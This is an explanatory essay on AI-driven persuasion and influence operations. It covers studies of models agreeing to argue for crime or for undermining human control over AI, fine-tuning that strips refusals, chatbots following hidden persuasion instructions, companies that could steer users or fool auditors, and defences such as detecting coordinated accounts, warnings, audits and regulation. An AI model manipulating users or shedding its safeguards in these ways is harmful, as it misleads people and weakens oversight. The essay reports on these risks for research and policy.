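In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues told each model to persuade a user of one of 600 claims, from "cake is better than pie" to calls for violent crime. A second model played the user, and a third checked each message for attempts to persuade. Since no human had to read the arguments, the team could include topics that would be unethical to test on people. The accompanying paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), shows that the third model counted any attempt, whether or not it would have worked.

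Models that almost always refuse to help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics.

In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on those topics, which shows that companies can fix the problem if they work on it. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to about 25% when it reasoned for longer before answering. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the increase between the two Gemini versions suggests that a good result for one model is weak evidence of how the next release will behave.

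Refusals on extreme topics would not stop most of the campaigns people worry about. A request to argue for lower taxes is legitimate, and the model has no way to detect whether the text will appear under a party's name or under five hundred invented names. Even on extreme topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control over AI.

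Models are also hard to compare because researchers treat refusals differently. Suppose a model moves opinions by ten points when it complies but refuses half of all requests. It scores ten if researchers ignore the refusals and five if they count each one as zero. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses the second method, which measures the product as users encounter it, and notes that the field has no common rule. The first method better indicates what an operator could do after removing the refusals.

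### What the companies' safety frameworks promise

Large AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointed out that the highest danger level in the old framework had described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. It's hard to see how such a model would not be a severe danger.

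OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four major risks. It sets danger levels for the other three but none for manipulation, so it specifies no result that would require OpenAI to hold back a persuasive model. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring how people use its models after release.

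There is a reasonable case for monitoring how models are used after release. How much damage a persuasive model does depends on the operator's accounts, money and audience, which no test before release can measure. OpenAI's monitoring has also caught real operations. But it covers only people who use OpenAI's services, and it would be a poor safeguard if the company itself wanted to steer its users.

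Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The framework gives no figure for "substantially" and describes the threshold as exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society has other defences.

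DeepMind tests its models on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that argued for one side, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. Participants could then commit to an action and put money behind their view. Google DeepMind (2026) measures how often a model tries to manipulate and how often it succeeds. These tests are better than tests on a simulated user, but the company that wants to release the model also interprets the results. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement in this way.

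Anthropic assesses manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy regulators, but its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation. When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework in December 2025, its summary did not mention manipulation, but by July 2026 the company listed it.

Regulation probably explains much of this. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation.

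### Why open models limit company rules

Company rules do not bind someone who runs a free model on their own computer, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. People who run these models can remove their safety training and train even a small model to be persuasive.

Commercial models can also lose their refusals through further training. GPT-4o refused on 10–40% of the most harmful topics before Kowal and colleagues trained it further on harmful examples, and almost never refused afterwards.

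Google DeepMind concedes that some safeguards protect society only if every developer of similarly capable models adopts them. A model's refusals still deter casual users and make the company's own products safer, but they do little against a state or a well-organised firm. Other defences therefore have to work even when the model complies with every request from its operator.

### Finding accounts that act together

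Platforms can look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, which works even if each post is harmless. Suppose 1,000 news links are circulating on a platform and each account shares 20 of them at random. Two accounts would have 0.4 links in common on average, and only about one pair in 40,000 would share five or more. A pair with 15 links in common almost certainly has the same operator or copies from the same source.

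Large platforms need a strict threshold for flagging accounts that share the same links. Even 10,000 accounts form 50 million pairs, so about 1,200 pairs would share five or more links by chance. Real people also don't choose links at random. Members of the same church or trade union share many of the same articles, and their activity surges when something happens to them.

A swarm could avoid detection by varying its links, wording and timing, or by copying the patterns of a genuine movement. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want detection to make attacks more expensive and more likely to fail, but do not expect it to stop every one. If an operator's accounts can never post the same link or post at the same time, the operator loses some of the coordination that makes a swarm useful. The team also proposes testing detectors against simulated swarms on artificial networks, since defenders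 rarely see how a real swarm makes decisions.

Detection has a great advantage over fact-checking, because the platform does not have to decide whether a post is true. But platforms have little incentive to search thoroughly for fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues suggest making monitoring compulsory, with public audits, and barring non-compliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. They also suggest optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably came from a swarm and let users hide them. If a system relies on user reports, swarms could abuse it by reporting their opponents.

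The most dangerous proposal in the article by Schroeder and colleagues is for defensive AI agents that post corrections wherever a platform has found manipulation. The agents would carry clear labels and work under independent oversight. The researchers acknowledge that a government that controlled the agents could easily use them against its critics. Too many agents would also add so much machine text that human posts would be hard to find.

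### Proving that a user is a person

A platform could ask each user to prove that they are a real person. In the most private version, an organisation checks someone once and gives them a cryptographic credential. The platform can confirm that the credential is valid and that nobody has already used it to open an account there, without learning the person's name. One operator could no longer create a thousand accounts without using other people's credentials.

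The initial check is the difficult part. Millions of people have no official identity document, and scanning faces or eyes creates a database that somebody could steal or misuse. A dissident may reasonably doubt a promise of anonymity from a government that wants to arrest him. Operators could also hijack verified accounts or rent them from their owners. In Moldova, a Russian-funded network paid real citizens to post propaganda, and all of them would have passed the check.

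A small subscription fee is simpler and needs no identity check. At $1 a month, 10,000 accounts would cost $120,000 a year. That would deter many spammers, but one of the Russian proposals for Africa had a budget of $600,000 a year, enough to cover the fees. The fee would also exclude some of the poorest genuine users.

Schroeder and colleagues still consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make manipulation harder, as long as verified people can post anonymously. It would suit some online groups better than others. A local group that discusses flood warnings might want to know that its members are real residents, while a forum for political exiles might be safer tolerating a few bots than asking members to prove who they are.

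### An observatory for influence operations

Each platform and AI company sees only part of an operation. The company that supplies the model may see the plan, X may see some of the accounts, and a newspaper may receive the fake expert's article. Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory to combine this information. It would be a network of universities, civil society groups and international organisations that agreed on standards of evidence, shared limited data and published verified reports of incidents.

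Such a body could settle some of the disputes that follow a suspected operation. After the French riots, for example, it could have reported how many accounts were fake and whether they had been active before the protests began. This would help real protesters as well as governments. But the body would depend on data from companies that have reasons to withhold it, and a careful investigation might take weeks, which is too slow to stop a false evacuation warning.

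### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

Many proposals would require chatbots to identify themselves. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this changes how persuasive they are. In the study, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some were told that they were talking to an AI, others to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, and the description made no detectable difference. Some people realised that the "expert" was an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

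*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. People's confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when they thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human, whom they saw as more neutral. People may care more about the source when their health is at stake, or may have grown more suspicious of AI by the time of this later study. The difference may also arise because the team excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group. Those who remained may have been more trusting, although they resembled the excluded people in age, education and initial belief.

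Labelling a political chatbot seems not to make it less persuasive when people already know it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" notice. At least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI, so the notice gave almost all of them no new information. A label could be more informative on a social network, where a fake account posing as a neighbour may look quite human, but the account's operator will not add one.

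### Warnings about motive

A third group in the same experiment saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot's effect on this group fell by about half, to 6.3 points. The group wrote slightly more messages than the control group and argued back more, so the drop was not simply due to people leaving early.

This kind of disclosure depends on the operator's honesty. A party that obeys the law would publish its instructions and lose half its persuasive effect, while a covert operation would publish nothing or harmless fake instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

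A general warning about AI persuasion can help protect people even if the AI's operator doesn't cooperate. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand showed people a few sentences before a conversation with an AI. The text explained that language models can make honest mistakes, but that someone can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, in which case they may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 60%).

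In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection. Apparently people need only a reminder that a chatbot may have an agenda, and a school, a browser or a public broadcaster could provide it. Measured in points rather than as a percentage, the average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, probably because some conversations had little effect even without a warning. Participants also read the warning just before they talked to the chatbot, and a lesson from a year earlier or a notice that appears every day might protect people much less.

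Warnings also seem weaker against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that told users what they wanted to hear. People warned that it was sycophantic trusted it slightly less, but they followed its advice about as much and felt just as understood. Labels may therefore do little to protect users of artificial companions, who come back partly to feel understood.

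### Do warnings weaken true messages too?

Warning people that a chatbot is biased against their party can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. It was instructed to be truthful. Before the conversation, some people read that the chatbot's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a real photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

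The warning reduced persuasion by 28% (uncertainty range 16% to 40%). Among people who read it, 22% completely abandoned their original view, compared with 34% of those who didn't. People who read the warning also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A politician who wants supporters to ignore a chatbot's corrections can therefore partly succeed by calling it biased.

A milder notice, which said that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts, had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it mentioned that somebody might be using the model to persuade. Together, the results suggest that people resist more when they suspect someone is using the AI to persuade them, and that a vague reminder that AI is imperfect is not enough.

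Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they did not test their warning on helpful or truthful persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that chatbot conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories appeared to work mainly by supplying relevant evidence. If a warning makes people discount evidence in general, it will also protect some false beliefs.

If a warning halves the effect of every conversation, it doesn't help someone who has one misleading conversation and one equally persuasive honest one, because the two cancel out with or without it. The warning helps people who mostly talk to misleading chatbots and harms those who mostly talk to honest ones. Since most chatbot conversations today involve no hidden political aim, a strong warning makes more sense where a chatbot carries a campaign's message than on every answer.

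Costello and colleagues instructed their chatbot to use only accurate arguments. This instruction is more selective because it weakened false messages far more than true ones, but unlike a warning, it depends on an honest operator.

### Alerts that people can check

In an emergency, people need a quick way to find out whether a warning is real. American emergency alerts pass through a federal system that accepts only messages with a valid digital signature from an authorised agency. Mobile networks then broadcast the alerts to every phone in the area, where they appear with a distinctive sound. Making phones display a forged alert this way is much harder than posting a picture of one in a chat group.

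This protection has gaps. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that fake mobile transmitters could send forged presidential alerts to nearby phones. A signature also proves only who sent a message, so it could not have prevented Hawaii's false missile alert, which came from the real agency. Hawaii later required a second person to approve such alerts and prepared a cancellation message in advance.

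Prepared denials help because an early correction can stop a rumour before most people have heard it. An agency can also save time by deciding beforehand who may issue a denial, and by keeping one public page that lists every active warning. Residents who know about the page can then reject a forged warning themselves because it isn't listed. The page must stay online when everybody opens it at once, and local radio and loudspeakers have to replace it where the network fails.

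Agencies can also warn people about likely forgeries before a disaster, a method known as prebunking. A town on a flood plain could tell residents each autumn how a real evacuation order will reach them and what officials will never ask them to do. The evidence on prebunking comes mostly from ordinary disinformation. In a 2022 field study on YouTube, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found that a short video about manipulation techniques made viewers about 5% better at recognising one when tested within a day. Nobody has tested whether prebunking would stop people from fleeing in response to a convincing false alarm, or make them slower to obey a real one.

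### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest rules. American states have passed narrower ones, and New York and California were among the first to regulate companion chatbots.

| Rule | Applies since | Main requirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 5** | February 2025 | Bans manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Small shifts of opinion will rarely qualify |
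| **EU AI Act, Article 50** | August 2026 | Chatbots must tell users that they are AI, unless this is obvious | Says nothing about the chatbot's aim |
| **EU political advertising regulation** | October 2025 | Advertisements must name their sponsor and explain any targeting | Does not govern chatbots |
| **California's bot law** | July 2019 | Bots may not deceive people about being artificial in order to influence a vote or a sale | Allows bots that identify themselves |
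| **New York's companion law** | November 2025 | Companions must regularly remind users that they are not human and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Does not address political persuasion |
| **California's companion law** | January 2026 | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors | Does not address political persuasion |

Disclosure laws mostly require the kind of label that made no difference in the British experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's advertising rules, so that a political chatbot would have to disclose its sponsor and purpose. But such rules can have side effects. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU when those rules took effect, which deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach voters.

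Twenty-eight American states also had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns by the end of 2025. These laws deal mainly with fake images, sound and video, and would not cover a chatbot that argues in text. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the federal communications regulator fined the consultant responsible $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges. Foreign operators are even harder to punish because they are rarely within reach of a court.

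The companion laws respond to a different danger, the deaths of young users. Their reminders that a companion is an AI might weaken its influence a little, but most users already know this. Neither law would prevent a new owner from giving an existing companion political opinions.

### Asking a chatbot the same questions again

To check whether a company is steering its users, outsiders can ask its chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers. They can also swap the names of two parties in otherwise identical questions to see whether the chatbot treats the parties differently.

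Detecting a shift in a chatbot's political lean takes far fewer responses than measuring an effect on voters. If half of a chatbot's answers lean towards one party and a change raises the share to 55%, auditors need about 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it to detect the difference reliably. At five cents each, the 3,200 answers would cost $160.

Auditors have to ask about the topics where a hidden instruction would show up. In the basic income experiment, questions about elections would have missed the instruction, which the chatbot followed in 11% of suitable conversations, such as those about jobs or taxes. An auditor who replayed 200 such conversations would have found about 22 mentions of basic income, far too many to be an accident if the previous version had made hardly any.

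A chatbot with a memory may also answer a long-standing user differently from a new test account, and a company could try to identify auditors and give them unobjectionable answers. Auditors can reduce both problems by using many ordinary-looking accounts or by asking real users to donate conversations. Even then, an audit shows only that the answers changed, not why, and a new model may favour a policy more because the evidence for it has improved.

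Companies can help by publishing their chatbots' standing instructions, as xAI began to do after Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in 2025. Outsiders can then check the instructions for crude changes, but they can't detect a slant that comes from training this way.

### The objection from free speech

Persuasion is a normal part of democracy, and a rule against it could silence people who have done nothing wrong. A small party may use AI because it can't afford canvassers, and an immigrant may use it to write to a newspaper in a language she speaks badly. If the authorities decide which messages count as manipulation, they can use that power against their opponents.

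In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes after a challenge that began with a parody video of Kamala Harris. The judge ruled that one law violated the right to free speech and that the other conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that regulators should look at who is speaking and whether accounts are secretly coordinated, rather than at the content. This answers much of the objection, because someone who loses 500 invented identities can still publish the same argument under his own name, and readers can judge it better when they know it comes from one person.

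The reply is weaker for measures that affect honest speakers. Detectors will sometimes mistake a real movement for a swarm, so accused users need a quick way to appeal. Compulsory identity checks would deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Disclosure has a drawback too. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, even though it had told them openly what it was doing. A health service that used a chatbot to help people stop smoking might face the same reaction.
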